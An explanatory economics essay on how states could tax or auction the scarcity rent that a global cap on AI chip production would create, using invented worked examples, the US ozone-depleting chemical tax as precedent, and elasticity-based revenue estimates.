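# Taxing AI chip scarcity rents to pay for compensation and compliance under a global cap

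## What a cap on AI chips would do and where the extra profit comes from

A global cap on AI chips would be an agreement between states to limit how many such chips, or how much total computing power, manufacturers may produce in a year. Its advocates expect it to slow AI development, because training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised processors. A cap would also raise prices. If buyers want more chips than manufacturers may lawfully make, they bid against one another, and the price settles above what a chip costs to produce. Economists call the extra profit a scarcity rent. A government could tax this rent, or collect it by auctioning the right to produce chips. States could spend the proceeds on compensating those who lose from the cap and on giving governments a reason to join and comply.

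No global cap on AI chips exists, and neither does a fund to receive the tax revenue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals to govern computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. It adds that they all depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that does not yet work well enough to police a treaty.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models, together with the high-bandwidth memory that quickly feeds it data. Chips are usually compared with the H100, sold by the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of sixteen H100s in 2025 as about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each.

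Very few firms can do any one stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips (the processor itself), and most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process that perhaps two or three plants can run. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative of comparable scale or yield for this step. Only SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron make high-bandwidth memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

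A producing state is one that hosts an essential stage of this chain (design, fabrication, memory or equipment). The United States, South Korea, the Netherlands and China qualify. Taiwan also qualifies in economic terms, though its disputed status complicates making it a party to any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. An excluded state hosts none of these stages, and under a cap it could only buy chips or go without. Most of the world falls in this group, including some rich and ambitious buyers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access.

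A cap on annual output would not restrict existing chips, which number about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. But AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, and Belfield regards the best ones as hard to stockpile, so most chips in use would fairly soon be ones made under the cap. Until then, scarcity would raise the value of existing chips. Their owners' gain is also part of the extra profit, and a levy on newly made chips would miss it.

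### Scarcity rent and market power

Taxi licences are a familiar example of how a cap creates extra profit. Suppose a city issues 1,000 licences when demand could support 1,500 cabs. Passengers compete for fewer cabs, so each cab takes in more than it costs to run, including the driver's wage. This surplus comes from the licence, since the same car and driver would earn nothing without one. If the city gives licences away, the first holders keep the surplus. When they sell, the buyer pays upfront for years of future surplus and then earns only an ordinary living. If the city auctions the licences instead, it collects most of the surplus.

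Under a chip cap, a quota (one producer's or one state's permitted share of the cap) plays the same role as a taxi licence. The scarcity rent is the part of a chip's price above its marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip, including a normal return to investors) that exists because the cap limits output. The rent exists only if states set the cap below the number of chips that firms would otherwise make and sell. The timing of a tax matters as much as it does with taxi licences, because once an investor has bought a quota at full price, the seller has already received the rent. A tax introduced later falls on the investor, who never received it.

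Unlike taxi rides, AI chips would be priced above cost even without a cap, because the leading designer has few serious rivals. This complicates taxing them. The market-power margin is the part of the price above cost that a dominant seller could charge without a cap. In an invented example, a chip costs $10,000 to make and the dominant seller charges $25,000 for it, so the market-power margin is $15,000. If states then impose a cap and the price rises to $45,000, the additional $20,000 is scarcity rent. A levy of $20,000 takes only what the cap created, while a levy of $30,000 also takes $10,000 of the profit the seller made before the cap.

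*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats scarcity rent and market-power profit together, describing rent taxes as a way to capture unusually high returns tied to either, as opposed to ordinary competitive profit. That may be good enough for a finance ministry, but it probably isn't for a cap, because the scarcity rent is the only new money the cap creates, and a company will fight much harder for a margin it already earns than for a windfall from a treaty. Once the cap is in force, nobody can observe what chips would have cost without it, so any division between the two is an estimate that the seller has every reason to dispute. A dominant seller may also already produce less than competing firms would, in which case a mild cap could be higher than actual output and create no rent.

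An ordinary shortage also raises prices, and the price alone doesn't show whether a shortage or a cap is the cause. In an open market, however, high prices pay for new factories, which bring prices back down. A cap prevents this. Prices may stay high for a while even after the cap is repealed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that if factories are already running at capacity, lifting a quota may yield no additional chips for several years.

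The company that sells the finished chip may have to share the rent with its suppliers. TSMC, the memory makers and ASML each supply something the others cannot replace, so each could raise its price to claim a share. The split depends on who holds the quotas and who bargains hardest, and it determines which governments can tax the rent. An excluded state cannot tax any of it at the source, because its companies pay the higher price while the profit arises abroad. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model the same problem for a country behind the technological frontier, where foreigners own part of the machines and the AI, and the income from that part leaves the country.

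### Which proposals would cap chips

Most proposals to limit AI do not cap chip production. An early example, the treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023, would prohibit AI systems whose development takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and regulate those above 10^21. This compute cap would limit how people use chips but not how many are made, so it would create no scarcity rent on chips. If anything, it would weaken demand for them by ruling out the largest training runs.

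Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals that are fairly detailed on enforcement, and only two of them include a cap on chip production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two. It proposes that countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan give production quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. It cites OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as one model. OPEC's members restrict output to raise the price, and they keep the proceeds. Chip makers that received free quotas would be in much the same position.

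The other is the draft agreement of November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council and govern the agreement by consensus. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and move every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Inspectors would track each new chip from the fabrication of its memory and processor, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

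This draft covers the cap in one paragraph, which allows the Executive Council to limit total annual production of AI chips so that no country builds up enough of them to leave the agreement and race ahead. The limit should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest expansion in approved uses. The draft doesn't specify a figure or a way to divide production between firms or states. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block any limit.

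It is hard to say whether such a limit would generate much rent. The same agreement outlaws the largest training runs and much AI research, so demand for chips would fall as well as supply. If demand fell further than output, the cap would not bind. But running existing AI models would stay legal, and the draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so buyers could not easily make up for fewer chips with better ones. The rent would depend on how much people would pay to run the models that were still allowed.

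### What the proposals say about money

The 2025 draft covers funding in a single sentence, under which members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget through assessed contributions (payments a member owes under an agreed scale) and set the scale themselves. At first, the United States and China would therefore pay for inspections worldwide.

The draft discusses compensation only for chip owners. Governments could buy chips to place in monitored facilities, or let owners keep them and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to make sure nobody repairs them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate owners for any chips it seized. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but the draft contains no levy on chips, common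 fund, payments to states or compensation to chip makers for lost sales. The Miotti and Wasil treaty commits parties to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, but has no article on funding or compensation.

The 2025 draft instead offers states access to chips. It sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders, and describes this as a positive incentive to join. Its drafters would add security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions where stronger persuasion proves necessary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* relies on a similar incentive in its plan for a compute reserve, which one or more governments would run to buy chips and then resell them or rent out their use. States would take part because the reserve would be the main or only route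 to advanced chips. The plan mentions recouping some costs from permitted uses. A reserve that bought chips at cost and resold them at the market price would in effect collect the scarcity rent.

Access to chips is an inducement, but a tight cap makes it hard to provide, because every chip promised to a new member is one that another member does not get. It also does little for Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which would worry about lost sales. Higher prices might make up for those losses if their companies kept the rent, but a tax would take that rent away. Belfield gives some reason to think payments matter less than this suggests. His proposed chip agreement needs only a small group of states to participate actively, and he expects shared concern about the risks of frontier AI to bring others in. That reasoning applies better to excluded states, which can do little without imported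 chips, than to the producing states whose factories the cap would restrict.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to a plan for the rent itself. The scenario, which is a recommendation, not a prediction, has the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, countries limit the growth of computing power through tradable permits, and the proceeds fund a citizens' dividend. Growiec and colleagues describe the permits as covering both computing power and robots and going to the highest bidder. But the money is meant to replace wages lost to AI, in a future where only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and not to reward foreign governments for respecting a limit.

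### From rent to adherence

For the rent to hold a cap together, the cap has to create the rent, a tax or an auction has to collect it, a fund has to pay it out, and the governments that receive it have to stay in the agreement because they would lose the payments by leaving. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund is the closest precedent for the last two steps, though its money came from richer states' contributions and not from a tax on scarcity. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. States may set the cap too loosely to create any rent, a producing state may collect the tax and keep it, and a fund that pays regardless of conduct gives nobody a reason to comply.

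The case for paying signatories is that they might have few other reasons to comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes pessimistically that signatories cannot switch off one another's AI hardware, and concludes that great powers would then have only minor material reasons to comply and would be deterred mainly by damage to their reputation. Regular payments would add a material reason, since the revenue lasts only as long as the cap does. But the high chip price that funds the payments is also what a cheat would earn on every chip made outside the quota, and it rises as the cap tightens.

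## Who bears a tax on chips whose output is capped

A cap would raise the price of AI chips even without a tax, and buyers might expect a tax to raise it again, as it would in most markets. If a government charges shoemakers $5 a pair and they only just cover their costs, they either raise the price or make fewer shoes, which also raises the price. Their customers end up poorer, even though the shoemakers send in the money. Tax incidence is the economists' term for who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment.

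A cap can change who bears the tax. When makers can sell only up to a fixed number of chips, competition among buyers sets the price, and a maker taxed on each chip can't charge more than buyers were already willing to pay. The tax then comes out of the scarcity rent, but only up to a certain rate, which is lower when one company dominates the market.

### Competing chip makers

Suppose, using invented figures, that many firms make identical AI chips at a marginal cost of $20,000 each, which includes a normal return to investors. If the firms together sell Q million chips a year, the price in thousands of dollars is 80 − 5Q. At 4 million chips the price is $60,000, and each further million lowers it by $5,000.

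Without a cap, firms add output as long as a chip sells for more than it costs to make. They stop at 12 million chips, where the price has fallen to $20,000 and no firm earns more than a normal return.

States now agree to cap output at 8 million chips a year. The price rises to $40,000 (80 − 5 × 8 = 40), while a chip still costs $20,000 to make. The scarcity rent is therefore $20,000 a chip, or $160 billion a year.

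Buyers lose more than makers gain. They pay an extra $20,000 on each of the 8 million chips they still buy, which accounts for the $160 billion. They also go without 4 million chips that they would have bought at the old price. Those chips were worth between $20,000 and $40,000 to them, so they lose an average of $10,000 on each, or $40 billion. Their total loss is $200 billion, and no tax can recover the $40 billion because nobody receives it. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, drew a similar distinction for a proposed American limit on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They estimated the cost to the economy at up to $342 million between 1980 and 1990, and separately described a transfer of wealth away from the industries that used CFCs and their customers.

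Suppose the government then charges an excise tax of $20,000 per chip. A maker sells a chip for $40,000, pays $20,000 in tax and covers its costs with the rest. It still earns a normal return, so it has no reason to cut production. Makers also can't pass the tax on to buyers. At $45,000 they would sell only 7 million chips, and any maker with unused quota could profit by undercutting the others. Output therefore stays at 8 million, the price stays at $40,000, and the government collects the whole $160 billion. If the tax were lower, buyers would pay the same price and makers would keep the difference.

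A cap with free quotas and a cap with a $20,000 tax therefore lead to the same output and price, and differ only in who receives the $160 billion. Fullerton (2001) argues more generally, in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, that governments can design taxes, permits and regulations to be equally efficient while distributing gains and losses very differently.

A tax of $25,000 is too high for this to work. The tax and the cost of production total $45,000, so makers would lose $5,000 on every chip sold at $40,000. They cut output to 7 million, which raises the price to $45,000. The cap no longer has any effect, because the tax now limits output. Revenue rises to $175 billion, but $35 billion of this comes from buyers, who pay $5,000 more for each chip. A finance ministry might well prefer this outcome, which is one way dependence on the revenue could distort the cap.

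Governments would also have to set the tax before they knew how strong demand would be. Suppose they choose $20,000 and demand then weakens, so that the price is 75 − 5Q. Eight million chips would sell for $35,000 each, but makers need $40,000. Output falls to 7 million and tax revenue to $140 billion. If demand strengthens instead, to 90 − 5Q, chips sell for $50,000 and makers keep $10,000 on each, or $80 billion in total. A government with the legal power to auction quotas could let bidders estimate demand instead.

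The tax also has to cover every chip under the cap. Suppose buyers are split equally between two countries and only one taxes chip purchases, at $20,000 a chip. Makers would send more chips to the untaxed country until they earned the same per chip in both countries after tax. Buyers would end up paying $50,000 a chip for 3 million chips in the taxing country and $30,000 a chip for 5 million in the other. The taxing country would raise only $60 billion, and its buyers would pay $10,000 more per chip than if neither country had a tax. Governments could prevent this by agreeing internationally to tax chips where they are made, or to have all buyers' governments charge the same rate.

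### One dominant seller

With Nvidia so dominant in chip design, it may be closer to reality to assume a single seller instead of many equal competitors.

A single seller must accept a lower price on all its chips to sell one more, an effect that a small maker can ignore. With the same costs and demand as before, the single seller earns $175 billion above cost by selling 5 million chips, $180 billion at 6 million, and $175 billion at 7 million. It would choose 6 million without any treaty and charge $50,000 for each.

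A cap of 8 million would therefore not bind, and it would create no scarcity rent. Every chip would still sell for $30,000 more than it costs to make, but that margin would come entirely from the seller's market power. If a government mistook it for scarcity rent and charged $20,000 a chip, the seller would respond as it would to an ordinary tax, by cutting output to 4 million and raising the price by $10,000 to $60,000. Buyers would therefore pay half the tax.

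Now suppose the cap is 4 million chips. The cap binds, the price is $60,000, and the seller's profit is $160 billion. The last chip sells for $60,000 but costs $20,000 to make. It also lowers the price of every chip by half a cent, which reduces revenue by $20,000 across 4 million chips. The last chip therefore adds $20,000 to profit, and if the tax is higher than that, the seller does better by not making it. At $20,000 per chip, the tax takes $80 billion of the profit, the most it can take before output falls below the cap.

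Competing makers under the same cap would keep producing until the tax reached $40,000 a chip, so the government could collect the full $160 billion. With two equal rivals, each treating the other's output as fixed, the limit would be $30,000 a chip, or $120 billion. How much a simple tax can raise therefore depends heavily on the number of serious competitors.

| Invented example | Chips a year (millions) | Price of a chip | Tax revenue ($ billion) | Makers' profit after tax ($ billion) |
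|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing makers, no cap | 12 | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Competing makers, cap of 8 million | 8 | $40,000 | 0 | 160 |
| The same with a $20,000 tax | 8 | $40,000 | 160 | 0 |
| The same with a $25,000 tax | 7 | $45,000 | 175 | 0 |
| Single seller, no cap or a cap of 8 million | 6 | $50,000 | 0 | 180 |
| Single seller, cap of 4 million | 4 | $60,000 | 0 | 160 |
| The same with a $20,000 tax | 4 | $60,000 | 80 | 80 |
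| The same with a $30,000 tax | 3 | $65,000 | 90 | 45 |

The government needs a tax on profit to take any of the remaining $80 billion without reducing output. If it takes half the profit, the seller still does best by maximizing total profit, so it makes the same number of chips. But a profit tax requires measuring costs, which the seller has an incentive to overstate, while a per-chip tax requires only counting chips.

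A single seller would also have more reason than competing makers to oppose the treaty. Competing makers gain $160 billion from a cap of 8 million chips, so a government could tax all of that gain and leave them as well off as before. A cap of 4 million cuts the single seller's profit from $180 billion to $160 billion, before any tax. The seller earns $10,000 more on each chip it still sells, or $40 billion of scarcity rent in total, but loses $60 billion of profit on the 2 million chips it may no longer sell. A tax of $20,000 per chip then takes all of the scarcity rent and another $40 billion that the company would have earned without a treaty, so it would be misleading to call it a windfall tax.

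### How the rent divides along the supply chain

The example has so far treated the chip maker as one company, but in practice a designer may have to share the rent with the foundry that fabricates its processors and with a memory maker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the competitive case, with a cap of 8 million chips and a rent of $20,000 a chip, the foundry uses its bargaining power to charge $8,000 more per chip and the memory maker charges $6,000 more. The designer keeps the remaining $6,000, so an official who looked only at the designer's accounts would find less than a third of the rent.

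A levy of $20,000 on the finished chip could still capture all of the scarcity rent. The designer can't pay $20,000 out of a $6,000 margin, so it would stop ordering unless its suppliers charged less. The suppliers would have to cut their prices to keep the sale, and once prices had settled, the levy would have come out of all three companies' profits. If contracts fixed the suppliers' prices for a year or more, however, output could fall below the cap until the companies renegotiated.

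A profit tax in the designer's home country would reach only the $6,000. If the United States instead collected the $20,000 levy, with the foundry in Taiwan and the memory maker in South Korea, $14,000 of it would come from Taiwanese and South Korean companies. Their governments would lose the tax they could have charged on that profit, and might tax it first. If three governments each charged $8,000 on their own stage of production, they would add $24,000 to the cost of a chip. Output would fall to 7.2 million and the price would rise to $44,000, although none of the three taxes is excessive by itself.

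Market power at several stages makes it even harder to tell whether a cap binds. In the extreme case, a monopoly foundry bears the full $20,000 production cost and sells at a single price to a monopoly designer, which adds its own margin. The foundry would charge $50,000, and the designer would sell only 3 million chips a year at $65,000 each, so even a cap of 4 million would have no effect. Companies can avoid some of this drop in sales by agreeing on volumes as well as prices, so the real outcome is probably less extreme.

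### Effects on investment

A tax that is too high might appear harmless for years. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to make, of which $8,000 pays for materials, energy and wages, and $12,000 repays investors for the factory and its equipment. Under the $25,000 tax, a maker that still sells at $40,000 has $15,000 left. That covers its running costs, so it keeps the factory open, but its investors are losing money and will not pay to replace equipment. Output would fall to 7 million chips only as the equipment wore out, and by then the government might have promised the revenue to someone. Cutting the tax would not restore the lost output until companies had rebuilt the capacity.

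The marginal cost of a chip excludes the cost of designing it, which the company spends before making the first one and recovers from its margin on each sale. A tax that took the entire margin would also leave nothing to pay for the next design. Supporters of a cap may not mind, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into faster AI chips anyway. But a cap might depend on some new designs, such as chips with built-in meters that inspectors can read. A profit tax with a deduction for approved research would therefore fit better than a flat levy.

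A flat levy on each chip would also favour more powerful chips. A company that puts twice the computing power into one chip can charge much more for it and pay the same tax. A cap that counted chips instead of computing power would also encourage the company to build larger ones to stay within its quota. Basing both the levy and the cap on computing power would largely remove this incentive. The United States solved a similar problem when it taxed chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

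### The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1987 the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries froze production of the most harmful CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989. They then had to cut production by 75 per cent by 1994 and end it almost completely by 1996 (Pasfield and Paeffgen 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*).

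The American government gave producers and importers free tradable permits for its allowed output, based on their past market shares. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, notes that these permits were valuable and partly made up for the companies' lost future sales, while industries that used the chemicals faced higher prices. Congress then introduced an excise tax from January 1990, in part to capture some of the permits' value. This is close to the worked example, but the single-seller case is also relevant because a handful of firms made most of the world's CFCs.

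The government taxed each pound of a chemical at a base rate multiplied by a factor for the damage that chemical did to the ozone layer. The factor was 1 for CFC-12, the refrigerant in car air conditioners, and 0.1 for methyl chloroform, a solvent. The base rate started at $1.37 and was $1.67 in 1992, before Congress doubled it to $3.35 for 1993. It reached $5.35 in 1995 and has risen by 45 cents a year since. Rooper (2024), in *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees*, gives the 2023 rate as $17.95.

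Congress taxed the chemicals in three ways. Manufacturers and importers paid when they first sold or used them. Importers also paid on goods that contained the chemicals or were made using them, including electronics that foreign factories had cleaned with CFC-113, so that foreign goods had no advantage over American ones. Other businesses that held stocks of the chemicals on 1 January when the rate went up owed tax on them by 30 June. Recycled chemicals were exempt.

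Limited exports were also exempt. Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, explains that this was partly to keep supplies cheap for countries outside the treaty, which might otherwise have built their own factories. Excluded states could respond to a chip cap in the same way. But exempting foreign buyers from a levy raises the price for domestic ones, as the two-country example shows.

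| Tax receipts ($ million) | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate per pound | $3.35 | $4.35 | $5.35 |
| Chemicals sold or used | 629.2 | 509.4 | 389.2 |
| Imported goods | 80.1 | 49.0 | 70.2 |
| Stocks | 47.8 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| Total | 757.1 | 611.8 | 515.3 |

These receipts come from Boroshok and from her later article for the US Internal Revenue Service, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*. The base rate rose by 60 per cent between 1993 and 1995, but receipts fell by almost a third. Companies reported selling or using 375 million pounds of the chemicals in 1993 and only 135 million in 1995. The phase-out required a steep fall in use anyway, so the tax did not necessarily cause it. Revenue can fall quickly when a cap keeps tightening. A tax on chips would raise steadier revenue if the cap stayed at the same level.

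The money went into the general budget without restrictions. The tax is therefore evidence that a state can collect scarcity rent, but not that it will share the proceeds with other countries.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Buyers who know that a tax is about to rise have a reason to stock up. The annual tax on CFC stocks removed this reason by charging holders the difference between the old rate and the new one. In 1993 the difference was $1.68 a pound for most CFCs, and stocks under 400 pounds were exempt.

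Stocks still grew. According to Boroshok, taxable inventories rose by 35 per cent during 1993, to 58.1 million pounds, and by another 7 per cent during 1994. Businesses were preparing for the scarcity they expected once production ended. By the time the ban took effect, American companies had set aside an estimated 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs for servicing air conditioners, at retail prices of $28 to $40 a pound. The base rate of tax in 1996 was $5.80 a pound. Dealers' costs explain some of the gap, but anyone who had bought early probably made a large gain that the government never taxed, because the tax on stocks was based on the tax rate rather than the price.

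Owners of existing AI chips would be in a similar position. In the competitive example, a company that bought a new chip for $20,000 the day before the cap would own a chip worth about $40,000 the day after. To capture that gain, a government would have to charge the full $20,000 levy on existing chips at the start, with reductions for older ones. A levy on new chips alone would also encourage companies to buy as many as possible before it took effect.

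Smuggled CFCs also escaped the tax. Pasfield and Paeffgen report that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. The Environmental Protection Agency checked permit holders but knew little about other importers, while customs officers knew who was importing CFCs but had not heard of the phase-out. Boroshok cites estimates of 20 million pounds of smuggled CFC-12 and about $100 million a year in lost tax.

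Pasfield and Paeffgen argue that the tax made smuggling more profitable. That depends on whether it raised the price. A smuggler earns the market price minus the cost of obtaining and moving the goods, so if a tax comes entirely out of the scarcity rent, the smuggler earns no more than under the cap alone. The tax would, however, tempt licensed makers to hide chips they were allowed to produce. A maker would avoid the $20,000 levy on each chip it hid, whereas without a levy it would gain nothing by hiding them.

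### How much the tax itself cut use

If the tax had come entirely out of scarcity rent, it would not have changed how much of the chemicals Americans used. Boroshok comes close to this view when she writes that limits on production would have raised prices with or without a tax, and that the tax "captures the revenues that would otherwise have flowed to producers". The appendix to *A U.S. Cap-and-Trade System to Address Global Climate Change* (Hamilton Project, 2007) likewise describes the tax as mainly a windfall-profits tax.

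Other accounts give the tax a larger role. Boroshok's article on 1993 cites Barthold's *Issues in the Design of Environmental Excise Taxes* (1994) for the view that the tax raised prices enough to cut use below what the treaty required. Fullerton's *Why Have Separate Environmental Taxes?* (1996) offers an explanation that fits both accounts. Congress wanted to tax the windfall, so it set the rate at the expected gap between the capped price and the cost of production. Producers then cut output below the treaty's limit. In Fullerton's account, the limit no longer constrained output, and the tax unintentionally restricted use instead. The same thing happens in the chip example when demand is weaker than the government expected.

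The weak point in this argument is that the treaty's limit was not the only one. The Clean Air Act of 1990 imposed a faster schedule in the United States, and Boroshok attributes the early reductions to that law and to the chemical industry's work on substitutes. So domestic permits could have held down American output even when it was below the treaty's limit. Permit prices would be better evidence, since companies pay nothing for permits when there are more than enough of them. The Hamilton Project counts 80 permit trades among 34 participants up to mid-1991, which suggests that permits still had some value, but companies may have traded for other reasons.

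CFC prices, however, suggest that the tax exceeded the scarcity rent, at least for the first two years. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American advocacy group, puts the original tax of $1.37 per pound at about twice the price of CFCs at the time. The scarcity rent on a pound of CFCs can't be more than its price. If the Institute's figure is right, and the price already reflected the cap, the tax was at least double the rent and must have raised prices or reduced sales. This is plausible because the cap was still loose then.

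By 1996 the position had probably reversed, with CFCs selling for many times the tax. The rate, fixed in advance, was most likely too high at first to be paid out of the rent, and later too low to capture most of it. A chip levy written into a treaty could err in both ways, and the parties would have to agree again to change the rate.

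## How much money the tax could raise

If a levy takes more than the scarcity rent, the excess comes from buyers or from profits the seller was already making before the cap. Estimating how much the levy could raise therefore means estimating the rent. The first step is to estimate how many chips firms would sell without a cap. The next steps are to estimate how far the cap would cut that number, how much the price would rise, and how the new price would compare with the cost of a chip. The result is the gross rent, and a government could collect only part of it.

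A 30 per cent cut in Nvidia's current sales would create a gross rent of between $59 billion and $314 billion a year. The range is wide because nobody has measured how buyers of AI chips respond to price.

### The calculation

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $430 billion a year. This baseline is approximate because it includes some products that a cap might not cover, such as general-purpose processors, and leaves out other firms' AI chips.

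Economists measure the response to price by the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If e is the same at every price, then

P1/P0 = (Q1/Q0)^(−1/e)

where P0 and Q0 are the price and the number of chips sold without the cap, and P1 and Q1 are the same quantities with it. The added rent is the price rise multiplied by the number of chips still sold, or (P1 − P0) × Q1.

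A 30 per cent cut makes Q1/Q0 equal to 0.7. If e is 1, the price rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43 per cent. Buyers still spend $430 billion, but they get chips that would have cost $301 billion at the old price, and the $129 billion difference is the added rent. If e is 2, buyers are more sensitive to price, so the price rises by only 20 per cent and the rent is $59 billion. If e is 0.5, the price slightly more than doubles and the rent is $314 billion.

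These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on the baseline. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the previous quarter were about $89 billion, or $356 billion at an annual rate. Using that baseline would have given rents of $49 billion, $107 billion and $259 billion.

| Cut in output | Added rent if e = 2 ($ billion a year) | If e = 1 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 43 | 91 |
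| 30% | 59 | 129 | 314 |
| 50% | 89 | 215 | 646 |

A tighter cap does not always produce more rent. If e is 2, the rent peaks at about $108 billion, when the cap allows a quarter of baseline sales, and falls if the cap is tightened further. If e is 0.5, the formula implies that the rent keeps growing however deep the cut, which can't be right. Even a 50 per cent cut would require buyers to spend $861 billion, twice what they spend now, on half as many chips, and many would probably stop buying before prices rose that far.

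The right baseline is what firms would have sold without the cap in the year it applies. This matters a great deal because the market is growing so fast. Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by 110 per cent in a year. If they would otherwise rise by another 50 per cent at current prices, a treaty that froze output would hold it one-third below that baseline. With e at 1, this would create $215 billion of rent.

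The formula also starts from a price at which everyone who wants a chip can buy one. If buyers already want 20 per cent more chips than they can get and e is 1, a 30 per cent cut would raise the price by 71 per cent instead of 43. But the first 20 points of that rise would come from the existing shortage, not the cap.

### Evidence on how buyers respond to price

The available estimates of elasticity are for cloud computing and AI services, not for chips. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects three for cloud computing. One study found 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013. A more recent one found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, which are rented shares of a computer. The third found about 0.5 where customers could choose between regular machines and cheaper spare capacity. Hull and Sattath caution that none of these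 measures demand for computing in general. Even if they did, the estimated rent would be three times as large with an elasticity of 0.5 ($314 billion) as with 1.2 ($104 billion).

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the price elasticity of demand for tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often offer the same open-source model at different prices. The first estimate was 0.55, but it ignored differences in quality between models. Allowing for those raised it to 1.08, and comparing companies that offered the same model on the same day gave 1.11.

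An elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a cap. It partly reflects customers switching to cheaper hosts, whereas a cap would raise the price of AI chips for every host at once. Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. They also note that OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, partly by price, so some of the measured response may come from the software rather than from customers' decisions.

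Such switching can be large. OpenAI discounted two of its models from 27 July to 14 August 2026, and daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6 times for one and 13.8 times for the other. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, most of OpenAI's gain in market share came from other AI companies. Treating those increases as the whole market's response to lower prices would greatly underestimate the rent.

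Estimates of elasticity for the whole market depend on how many potential customers are not yet buying, which researchers have to assume. Lisk (2026), also using OpenRouter data, obtained an elasticity of about 0.78. When he assumed that the potential market was 1.5 times a reference size instead of twice that size, the elasticity rose to about 1.10. That change alone would take about $60 billion off the estimated rent from a 30 per cent cut.

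Theoretical papers tend to assume that demand is more responsive. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects an elasticity above 1 for running AI models, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42, but the figure comes from a simulated price cut and so reflects the model's assumptions. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also has no estimate from data, but argues that developers trying out ideas are very sensitive to price, while users in medical diagnosis or industrial robotics are hardly sensitive at all. If the second group grows faster, elasticity will fall.

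An elasticity estimated for AI services also needs adjusting before it is applied to chips, because chips are only part of the cost of a service. If they made up half the cost, a 10 per cent rise in chip prices would raise the cost of the service by 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.1 for the service, purchases of it, and so of chips, would fall by 5.5 per cent, making the elasticity for chips 0.55. Over several years it would be higher, since data centre operators could keep old chips longer and programmers could write software that needs fewer of them.

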